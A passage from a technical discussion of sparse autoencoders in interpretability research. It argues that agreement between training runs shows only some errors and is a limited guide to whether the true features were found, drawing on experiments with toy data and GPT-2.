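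Agreement between runs is not always a lower bound on agreement with the true features either. In Wang and colleagues' toy experiment, plain autoencoders agreed with each other more closely than with the planted features. The uniqueness theorems that Song and colleagues cite imply that runs will agree if only one dictionary fits and every run finds it. They don't imply that runs that agree have found the true features, because the training objective can favor the same wrong dictionary each time.

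Comparing training runs reveals errors that depend on the random starting point, but not errors that all the runs share because of their data, width, sparsity or objective. For example, if every run learns the four composed latents for colors and shapes, the MCC between any two runs is 1, but their MCC with the true features is 0.71. Absorption and hedging can also recur in every run.

There is some evidence that autoencoders trained on real networks share quirks across runs. In Makelov and colleagues' study, autoencoders often split the order of the two names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences, and these groups had little overlap and no clear meaning. The latents for this attribute were still more similar between runs with different random seeds or training sentences than chance would predict. The researchers caution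 that such a split might be a good description of the network's states. But if it is an error, agreement between runs would not reveal it.

Choosing settings by agreement could make a dictionary worse. Song and colleagues report that on planted data, agreement falls when there are too many or too few active latents, which would make it useful for choosing $k$. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders, the share of stable latents fell steadily from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. Selecting for stability would therefore favor the smallest $k$, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest that many language-model autoencoders already have too few active latents. Findings about architectures also conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues found that plain L1 autoencoders were the most stable, though they reconstructed less accurately, whereas Song and colleagues found the highest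 agreement with TopK and BatchTopK.

Agreement between runs detects some failures that other tests miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although many still received convincing automatic descriptions. Low agreement is therefore a warning that a run's individual latents may be arbitrary, unless the runs merely differ in how they divide the same plane. High agreement rules out that problem but doesn't show that the shared latents are the true features.
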